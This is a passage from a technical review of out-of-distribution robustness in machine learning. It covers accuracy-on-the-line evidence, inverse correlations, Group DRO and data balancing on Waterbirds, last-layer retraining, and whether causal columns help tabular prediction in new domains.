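$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+m}{\sqrt 2}\right), \quad \text{compared with } \Phi(1) \approx 84\% \text{ for the stable feature alone.}$$

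ERM therefore loses when $m$ is below $\sqrt2 - 1$, or about 0.41. It scores 90% at $m=0.8$, 76% at $m=0$, and 50% with a full reversal ($m=-1$). ERM can lose without a reversal because it gives the spurious feature as much weight as the stable one, and so takes in all of its noise. It also loses if $m$ stays at 1 but the variance of the spurious feature more than triples.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading OOD datasets, including ones from DomainBed and WILDS. They found that most display accuracy on the line and concluded that these are probably misspecified for testing robustness to spurious features. The OODSelect study, described below, gives correlations between in-distribution and OOD accuracy for some of the datasets: 0.81 on PACS with sketches as the test environment, 0.86 on chest X-rays and 0.89 on the camera-trap pictures. For new benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues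 recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the data without being designed by a researcher.

The correlation is only an indirect sign of whether a dataset qualifies. In the Gaussian example with $m=0$, suppose every model weights the two features equally and the models differ only in how much random error they add. Their transformed accuracies lie exactly on a line, with OOD values half as large as the in-distribution ones. Yet a model that used only the stable feature would beat the best of them by eight points in the test environment. The positive correlation shows that models with less random error do better in both environments. Testing whether the spurious feature does harm requires comparing models that rely on it to different degrees.

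### Models that earlier studies left out

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that some researchers found no inverse correlations because of the models they chose to study. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues had found positive correlations, vertical and horizontal lines, and clouds with no trend, but no inverse correlations.

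Teney and colleagues looked for one in Camelyon17. They took ten networks pretrained with different random seeds, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten further seeds for one to ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 ERM models. They repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 classifiers at once and penalizes them for responding to the same features, which produced another 24,000 models.

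In-distribution and OOD accuracy rose together at first, but past a certain point OOD accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy kept rising. With ERM alone, the decline was visible for nearly all of the ten networks, though over a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy. It was obvious with the more varied classifiers. When Teney and his co-authors kept only the ERM models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the decline disappeared and the vertical line from the earlier study reappeared.

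They found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets. In one, a model has to sort abstracts of research papers from different periods into 172 subject categories. Another is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that reverses the link between birds and backgrounds.

For a moderate shift, the Gaussian example predicts that OOD accuracy will rise and then fall as the model relies more on the spurious feature. Suppose the stable feature has a weight of 1, the spurious one has a weight of $w$, and $m=0.5$. As $w$ goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1, in-distribution accuracy rises from 84% to 91% to 92%, while OOD accuracy goes from 84% to 87% to 86%. The model with the best OOD accuracy uses the spurious feature, but less than ERM does. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) likewise reports that, when the data contain a spurious correlation, the accuracies of different models form a moon shape instead of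 a line.

The curve matters for a method of estimating OOD accuracy without labels. On datasets with accuracy on the line, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows the same line as their accuracy, so one can estimate accuracy by measuring agreement on unlabelled data. *Accuracy on the Curve* reports that with a spurious correlation, the points for agreement lie above those for accuracy. Two models that use the same failing feature often agree on the wrong answer, so the method would overestimate their accuracy.

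Mistakes in the training labels can also reverse the correlation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Accuracy on the wrong line* with a version of Colored MNIST whose test set has clean labels and a weaker link between colour and label. In-distribution and OOD accuracy rose together when the training labels had little noise, but moved in opposite directions when they had more. The researchers also found a reversal on satellite images. The correlation stayed positive if training stopped before the network had fitted the noisy labels. An inverse correlation can therefore depend on training time as well as on how the environment changed.

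### Subsets that the average hides

Even where the overall correlation is positive, better models may do worse on part of the test data. Salaudeen, Zhang and their co-authors designed a search procedure called OODSelect to find such parts. It starts from a table with one row for each of up to 4,200 trained models and one column for each test example. An entry is 1 if the model classifies the example correctly and 0 if not. For a chosen subset size $S$, the procedure looks for the $S$ examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with in-distribution accuracy:

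$$\min_{s \in \{0,1\}^d} \; \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\, \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \textstyle\sum_j s_j = S.$$

There are too many subsets to try them all, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and penalizes departures from the intended subset size. The researchers chose the examples using one group of models and measured the correlation on other models.

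The table lists the largest subsets they found with a correlation of $-0.3$ or lower.

| Test data | Examples in the full test set | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, one photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
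| Terra Incognita, one camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Smaller subsets can have much stronger inverse correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found 1,000 of the camera-trap pictures with a correlation of $-0.77$. These included pictures of bobcats behind obstacles and in infrared light, whereas the excluded pictures showed animals in daylight in the middle of the frame, much like the training data. On the X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs.

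Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation of the full set, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the examples OODSelect picks are not just the hardest ones. The inverse correlation in its selections also carried over to new models, though it was weaker when the models used for selection and those used for testing belonged to different families of networks.

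Accuracy may fall only slightly on these subsets, though, because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not by how much. If accuracy drops by 20 points on 100 examples and stays the same on 400 others, it drops by only 4 points on all 500, and the correlation is still close to $-1$. The 77% figure therefore doesn't mean that better models do worse throughout three quarters of the X-rays.

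It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from spurious features. A better model is more likely to give the right answer on a mislabelled example and be marked wrong for it, so a search for inverse correlations will tend to pick up mislabelled examples. The comparison with the most misclassified examples doesn't rule this out, because that group may mix hard examples, on which better models score higher, with mislabelled ones, on which they score lower. Salaudeen, Zhang and their co-authors tried to describe the subsets by having AI models caption and compare the images, but the results were inconsistent. They also point out that many features networks use are imperceptible to people.

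The subsets are specific to the training data as well. Vision-language models, which can classify the pictures from a verbal description without training on the benchmark, had positive correlations from 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected examples. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because neither set of pictures comes from such a model's training distribution, or both do if it saw the public datasets during pretraining.

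### Benchmarks that disagree

Some datasets rank methods differently, as we would expect if they test different things. *OoD Bench* (2022) groups benchmarks by their dominant kind of shift. In one group, the test images mainly contain features missing from the training data, such as a new drawing style, while in the other, the link between a familiar feature and the label changes. Algorithms that did well on one group did less well on the other. An average over DomainBed combines results from both kinds of shift.

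*Spawrious* (2023) presents an image benchmark in which the pairing of classes and backgrounds changes between training and test. It followed DomainBed's tuning procedure but did not reproduce the near tie that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found. ERM was the worst method, 7.30 points below the best on average. Comparing ERM with the best of several methods can exaggerate the gap, because the top method may have been lucky, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

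Other benchmarks are designed to do the opposite. *NICO++* (2023) is designed to combine a large shift in the images with only a limited change in the relation between image and label. This makes it a good test of whether a model recognises a dog in an unfamiliar setting, but a poor test of whether the model has learned to use the setting as a cue, because a strong result for ERM is then close to what theory predicts.

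Benchmarks chosen because ERM fails on them can't show how often it fails in practice. *Spawrious* and Colored MNIST show that the failure is possible, and someone who reverses a correlation by hand can make it as severe as they like. The audit by Salaudeen, Chiou and their co-authors is closer to a survey, but its main finding can be read two ways. If most existing datasets show accuracy on the line, either their makers overlooked the harmful shifts or such shifts are uncommon where people collect data. WILDS gives the second reading some support, because two of its datasets, the satellite images and the camera traps, show accuracy on the line even though its creators picked shifts that lowered ERM's accuracy.

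That support is limited because the line describes averages over the whole test set. In the chest-tube example, untreated patients might be a small share of the images at every hospital. A model that misses these patients, who most need the diagnosis, could still do well on average at every hospital.

### Scores where the test qualifies

Other methods may do no better than ERM even on a benchmark where ERM does badly. The reversed environment of Colored MNIST is designed to make ERM do badly, yet IRM beat ERM there only when test data was used to choose the model. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) reports that most domain generalization algorithms fail on this dataset.

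Changing the training environments helped more. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes adding another environment to Colored MNIST. When colour matched the label 70% of the time there, the baseline algorithms' worst-case accuracy remained far below their typical accuracy. When colour matched it only 20% of the time, the gap was much smaller.

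The accuracy of colour as a cue in training explains the difference, without reference to any special objective. With the reversed environment held out for testing, colour is right 80% of the time on average in training after the first addition, so it is still a better cue than shape, which is right 75% of the time. After the second addition, colour is right only 63% of the time, so even ERM should favour shape.

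Camelyon17 is the natural dataset that comes closest to testing for spurious relationships, because a model's accuracy on the training hospitals doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on new ones, and the two are sometimes inversely correlated. Yet IRM and CORAL did much worse than ERM on it. Galstyan and colleagues found that making features invariant across the training hospitals lowered the quality of those features at new hospitals.

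Some alternatives beat ERM on the hospital data with a copied label when the spurious link was strongest. But Zhang and colleagues found that even then they did poorly compared with a model trained and tested without the copy. The stricter tests therefore give reason to doubt ERM, and *Spawrious* shows that some alternative can beat it, but these tests don't show that IRM or Group DRO is generally better.

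Stricter tests also bring back the model-selection problem seen on Colored MNIST. Teney and colleagues conclude that when in-distribution and OOD accuracy are inversely related, studies that select models by in-distribution accuracy will necessarily miss the models with the best OOD accuracy. They acknowledge that there is still no reliable way to identify those models.

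## Group DRO on Waterbirds

If accuracy on ordinary validation data is a poor guide, one remedy is group DRO, which labels each training example for the suspected cue and trains for accuracy on the group where the model does worst. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, group DRO reached 91% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 64% for ERM.

### From a ball of distributions to groups

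Distributionally robust optimization treats training as a game. The learner chooses the model's parameters $\theta$, and an adversary then chooses the distribution $Q$ from an uncertainty set $\mathcal Q$ that makes the expected loss as large as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal Q} \; \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

$\mathcal Q$ is often a ball containing every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. The adversary can then give each example a weight $r$, as long as the weights average 1 and stay close enough to 1. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that in classification this form of DRO yields the same classifier that is best for the training distribution.

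The reason is easiest to see when the loss counts mistakes. The adversary gains by moving weight from correct predictions to mistakes, and it makes no difference which mistakes get the weight. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate $\varepsilon$, and ranking classifiers by either one gives the same order. If the ball limits the average of $(r-1)^2$ to $\delta$, for example, the worst-case error is $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\delta\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$ until it reaches 1. With $\delta = 1$, a classifier that errs on 5% of the training distribution has a worst-case error of 27%, and one that errs on 10% has a worst-case error of 40%.

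Networks train on smoother losses such as cross-entropy. For these losses, Hu and colleagues proved that DRO over a ball still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for the training distribution, provided that data are unlimited and the classifier is unrestricted. With a restricted model, any DRO solution is also a stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) of ERM with a steeper loss. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers without preparing it for a particular shift. They partly blamed the ball's flexibility and recommended building in assumptions about how the distribution can change.

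Group DRO makes such an assumption. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into $m$ labelled groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and the adversary can change only the proportions in which they are mixed. A weighted average of group losses can't exceed the largest of them, so the worst mixture consists of a single group:

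$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g \in \{1,\dots,m\}} \; \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

The two uncertainty sets can lead to different classifiers. Suppose a cue misleads in groups that make up 5% of the data. A classifier that follows the cue is wrong on all of that 5% and right on the rest, while one that ignores the cue is wrong on 10% of every group. DRO over the ball above selects the first classifier, because its worst-case error is 27% instead of 40%. Group DRO selects the second, because its worst-group error is 10% instead of 100%.

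### The algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues train the network and the adversary together. Each group has a weight $q_g$, and the weights start out equal. Every step of training then does the following:

1. Draw a group $g$ at random and a labelled example from it, and compute the loss $\ell$ on that example.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
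4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the network's parameters, scaled by $q_g$.

In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.1 and 2.0 and equal starting weights, and the step size is 1. The new weights before rescaling are $0.5\,e^{0.1} \approx 0.55$ and $0.5\,e^{2.0} \approx 3.69$. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.13 and 0.87. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give 0.02 and 0.98. With a step size of 0.1, the first update would move the weights only to 0.45 and 0.55.

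An earlier algorithm for the same problem trained only on whichever group currently had the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They proved that their own algorithm converges when the loss is convex, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The algorithm's extra computation adds less than 5% to the running time.

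### Birds on new backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of the photographs in one dataset, using the outlines supplied with it, and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

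| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, who identify the 56 images as waterbirds on land. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the same four sizes with land and water swapped throughout.

A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the training images right but every image in the two small groups wrong. In the validation and test sets, however, half the birds of each type appear on each background, which gives enough examples to measure accuracy in the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a validation set would normally be as skewed as the training set, which would make it harder to choose settings by worst-group accuracy.

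They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, under three levels of regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The averages weight the four groups by their shares of the training data.

| Regularization | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
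| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping, after one pass through the data | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

The strong penalty is 10,000 times the standard one. Stronger regularization helped Group DRO's worst group and badly hurt ERM's.

### When the weights stop mattering

With standard regularization, both networks classified every training image correctly and had almost no training loss. If the loss is zero on every example, it is zero in every group, so the network minimizes the average loss, the worst-group loss and every weighted sum of group losses. The gradients are zero too, so multiplying them by a large $q_g$ changes nothing. The network has fitted the 56 waterbirds on land, perhaps by memorizing them, but still misclassifies many new images of this kind.

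A regularized network can't fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, and ERM can misclassify nearly all of them with little effect on its average loss. With early stopping, its worst-group accuracy on the training set was 7.1%. Group DRO prevents this by giving more weight to groups with high loss. Under the strong penalty, its worst-group training accuracy was 97.5%, compared with 35.7% for ERM.

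This argument does not explain why Group DRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds with standard regularization. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly there, but that description fits their CelebA results better, where both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. The task on CelebA is to tell whether the person in a photograph is blond, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 celebrity photographs in the training set show blond men. On Waterbirds, the weights still affected training before the network had fitted every image, which may have led it to a different solution.

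Even a regularized network overfits small groups more than large ones. Under the strong penalty, Group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test on the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C=2$, which gave the best worst-group validation accuracy, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

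With each method tuned separately, Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group and 93.5% on average, while ERM reached 63.7% and 97.0%. ERM would therefore still be more accurate on new images with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set.

### What reweighting can and cannot do

Later proofs support the point about zero training loss. In linear regression with more features than examples, each step of gradient descent starting at zero adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the model, whatever the group weights are. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such sum fits all the labels, and every positive weighting converges to it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends this kind of argument to weights that change during training but eventually settle. Idrissi and colleagues point out a similar result for classification.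 When a linear classifier can separate the classes, unregularized logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin, whatever positive weights are used.

A more basic limit concerns which groups exist. In the IRM paper, Arjovsky and colleagues analysed robust training over environments, with a baseline $r_e$ subtracted from each loss so that a noisy environment does not dominate:

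$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}} \big(R^e(f) - r_e\big).$$

Under standard regularity conditions, the minimizer of this objective is a stationary point of $\sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f)$ for some weights $\lambda_e \ge 0$ (their Proposition 2), so robust training is closely related to ERM on some mixture of the training environments. In their Example 1, where the noise variance is 10 or 20, the best linear predictor for any such mixture puts a weight between 0.91 and 0.95 on $X_2$, the effect of the label, so no mixture gives a predictor that relies only on the cause.

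Colored MNIST shows why the definition of the groups matters. If the groups are the two original training environments, colour is a better cue than shape in both, and so in any mixture of them. Shape becomes the better cue if the groups are the four combinations of label and colour, because colour predicts the label correctly only half the time in an equal mixture of those. The Waterbirds groups are likewise combinations of label and background. In DomainBed, where each environment was a group, Group DRO did slightly worse than ERM on average.

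When the loss is non-convex, group DRO can still do better than any fixed weighting of the groups. Sagawa and colleagues proved that some fixed weighting gives the same solution when the loss is convex, but they also constructed a non-convex counterexample with two data points and one parameter. In that example, the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimizing any fixed weighted sum leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

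A simpler method, which samples equally from each group during training, reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, only 3.4 points below Group DRO. The difference was larger on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious cue is a negation word such as "never", which is more common in contradictions. Group DRO scored 77.7% on the worst group, ERM 66.4%, and equal sampling 64.8%.

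### Throwing away most of the data

Idrissi and colleagues tested an even simpler method, which discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

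| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Equal groups by discarding data | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

On Waterbirds, discarding 95% of the images gave the highest score, though the differences between the three methods that use group labels in training were within the error bars. Idrissi and colleagues, who searched a wider range of settings, including batch size and learning rate, measured 85.5% for ERM, over 20 points more than Sagawa and colleagues had. The gap between ERM and Group DRO shrank from 28 points to less than two.

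Discarding data also depends less on regularization, because it changes which examples the network has to fit. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only runs without early stopping or a strong penalty on the weights, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for this method and by 10.3 points for Group DRO. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to equalize the groups can reduce the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails. Such a classifier depends on the most extreme examples, and a larger group tends to have more extreme ones.

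MultiNLI is an exception. Negation words occur in only about 7% of its training pairs, so the network has to learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing loses more information than it gains here, and that Group DRO does better because it can correct for a mild spurious correlation without removing it entirely.

### Retraining the last layer

A network may already have much of what it needs for the small groups after ordinary training. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks with ERM on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

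| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, usual images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

When the background was removed, the network trained without any birds on the wrong background classified birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. It had learned features of both the bird and the background, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

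Deep feature reweighting, the method from Kirichenko and colleagues, trains a network with ERM, discards the last layer, and fits a new one on a small dataset with equal-sized groups. The rest of the network stays fixed, so the second stage is just logistic regression. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. For Group DRO, Kirichenko and colleagues list 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the same datasets. The first three Group DRO figures match the 2019 results.

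The comparison on Waterbirds isn't quite equal, because deep feature reweighting fits the last layer on validation images, which Group DRO uses only to choose its settings. Going by the proportions Sagawa and colleagues describe, the validation set has roughly 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gave both methods the same number of examples from the small groups, and Group DRO generally corrected the models more. The study attributes this to Group DRO's ability to change every layer and use the whole training set.

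That explanation seems to conflict with *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), which found that Group DRO barely improves the features. After last-layer retraining, a network first trained with ERM scored 91.1% on the worst group and one first trained with Group DRO scored 90%, with similar results on all the datasets. Retraining the last layer didn't improve the best Group DRO networks, so their last layers were already close to optimal. The two findings are compatible if Group DRO mainly learns a better last layer and has more data to learn it from.

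The group balance of the retraining data matters more than the retraining itself. Earlier work had found gains even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining doesn't improve on ERM when the held-out set has exactly the same group balance as the training set, but improves on it by a large margin when the held-out set is better balanced. They had first suspected that the gains might come from the way networks compress the features of their training examples, but their experiments didn't support this. Two variants that need no group labels for retraining turned out to balance the groups indirectly, one by equalizing the classes and the other by giving more weight to examples on which the ERM network does badly.

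The method also requires ERM to have learned the stable feature. In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' artificial datasets, each image has a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always predicted the label in training, the vehicle was hard to recover from the network's features. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but that the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious features.

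### What the group labels buy

Some methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice first trains an ERM model briefly, assuming it will learn the easy, spurious cue and misclassify the examples that contradict it. It then trains a second model on data that repeats the misclassified examples many times. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7%, and that of two related methods as 88.5% and 89.0%. But when Idrissi and colleagues reran Just Train Twice with the same tuning as ERM, it scored 85.6%, against 85.5% for ERM.

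All of these methods still use group labels on the validation set to choose their settings. To measure how much this matters, Idrissi and colleagues instead chose models by their average validation accuracy. The table gives the resulting worst-group test accuracies, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Models chosen by average accuracy | Models chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
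| ERM | 57.9 | 73.5 |
| Equal groups by discarding data | 68.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 65.6 | 80.5 |

Using group labels only to choose the model raises ERM's score by 15.6 points, and replacing ERM with Group DRO adds another 7.0. About two thirds of the total gain therefore comes from group labels on the validation set. ERM chosen with those labels also scores higher than Group DRO chosen without them.

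GEORGE, an older method, needs no group labels at any stage. According to *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), it clusters the features of an ERM network, runs Group DRO on the clusters, and chooses the model with the highest accuracy on its worst cluster. Its success depends on whether the clusters match the groups that matter.

Group DRO can help even when the group labels are imperfect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. Choosing the lipstick label still required someone to suspect that something related to gender was the problem.

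Waterbirds is therefore a more favourable test than IRM or causal representation learning usually faces. Its creators added the spurious cue themselves, so they could label every image for it. The training set contains images that contradict the cue, and the test measures accuracy on the same four groups. In the original Colored MNIST, by contrast, IRM has to infer from a small difference between two environments that colour is unreliable. Causal representation learning has to discover the variables that Group DRO receives as labels.

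The advantage shrinks if the makeup of the groups changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a version of Waterbirds in which the small groups contain a different mix of species at test time. Most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy on it. The paper's method, which lets the adversary alter the distribution within each group as well as the group proportions, largely kept its accuracy. Some of the original Waterbirds labels are wrong, and the method also beat Group DRO on a version with corrected labels.

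Small improvements on the standard version are hard to interpret because papers often copy their baseline figures from earlier work. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* takes all its Group DRO figures from earlier papers. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) reports 87.8% accuracy on the worst group for an adaptive version of Group DRO and 86.0% for the original. The 86.0%, and the average accuracy of 93.2% reported with it, match the early-stopping result from 2019. The tuned model from 2019 scored 91.4% on the worst group, higher than the adaptive version's 87.8%.

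A high rank on Waterbirds may not carry over to other data either. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods and found that deep feature reweighting was best on Waterbirds but second worst on NICO++. To gauge how much a spurious link adds to a dataset's difficulty, they measured whether a model trained with extra weight on small groups predicts the worst group better than ERM does. It did on Waterbirds but not on NICO++. They advise practitioners to use this measure to find the benchmark most like their own data, and to choose a method by its results there. Taking the measure again requires group labels.

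## Causal features in sixteen tabular prediction tasks

Group DRO requires someone to identify the misleading cue, and invariant causal prediction requires variables that are meaningful on their own, which pixels are not. Tables of survey answers or hospital records have named columns, such as age, occupation or blood pressure, so an expert can pick the ones that plausibly cause the outcome and train an ordinary model on them. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 classification tasks. In a new domain, models trained on the causal columns did not outperform models trained on all the columns in any task.

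### Sorting the columns

The tasks come from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen belong to TableShift, an earlier benchmark of tables that divide naturally into domains, such as regions or schools. Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns using medical and social research on each outcome. They called a column causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The wider set of arguably causal columns also includes those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them.

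For diabetes, the causal columns are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people often change what they eat after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, meaning that diabetes contributes to them.

| Task | What separates the domains | All columns | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Region (New England held out) | 23 | 15 | 4 |
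| Unemployment | Education (no high-school diploma held out) | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | Region (the South held out) | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Hypertension | Body-mass index (overweight and obese held out) | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Insurance (Medicare held out) | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The strict rule leaves very few features in some causal sets. For deaths in intensive care, the set consists of age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, with no vital signs. Direct causes give a stable predictor only if none is missing, so the arguably causal set, which is meant to cover all the causes that the table records, is the fairer test of the theory.

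For each set of columns, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and several neural networks. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, they added 11 more, including IRM. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

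### Accuracy and the drop between domains

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every column had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the training domains and the new one. The models that used the arguably causal columns likewise did at least as well in every task as those that used the causal ones.

The error bars matter because some of the differences are tiny. For diabetes, the out-of-domain results for all three sets of columns and for a constant prediction fit on an axis from about 82.5% to 83.5%, so they are nearly tied. The axis runs from about 95% to 96% for unemployment and from about 60% to 80% for income, where the choice of columns makes a large difference.

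In seven tasks, models lost significantly less accuracy on moving to a new domain when they used all the columns than when they used only the causal ones. A smaller loss might still have made a causal model worth having, but the causal columns had this advantage only for deaths in hospital, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Models with causal columns came close to doing this in seven of the 16 tasks.

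Adding anti-causal columns to the causal or arguably causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks that have them. Models using only the anti-causal columns predicted no better than a constant, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

Nastl and Hardt expected to have misjudged some columns, so they repeated the experiment with single columns removed from the causal set or added to the arguably causal one. They also tried 500 random subsets of columns in each of 14 tasks. These checks and their other additional tests required about 468,000 more models, and only one task had a subset that beat the full table. That task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool, and the new domain consists of other schools. Every random subset that did better left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. The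 mix of skills differs a good deal between schools, but the skill is also one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception does not support causal selection.

### Why a non-causal column can help

Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal columns one at a time. On the food-stamp task, accuracy fell significantly when they removed the column that records a person's relationship to the head of the household. They suggest that this column indicates the kind of household, which is informative about food stamps in every region.

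An example shows how such a column can both raise accuracy and reduce the drop. Suppose that hardship, which the table doesn't record, affects 20% of households in one state and 50% in another. In both states, 80% of households in hardship receive food stamps, and 10% of the others do. A model with no information about hardship predicts that no household receives food stamps, which is right for 76% of households in the first state and 55% in the second.

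We can add a column for public health coverage, which does not cause food-stamp receipt but matches hardship 90% of the time in both states. A model that predicts "yes" for covered households is right 80% of the time in the first state and 78% in the second, so accuracy drops by about two points between states instead of 21.

The column is not invariant, because the share of covered households that receive food stamps is 58% in the first state and 73% in the second. A method that requires equal probabilities would reject the column, even though "yes" is the better prediction for these households in both states. It would also reject the model without the column, because the overall share of recipients is 24% in the first state and 45% in the second.

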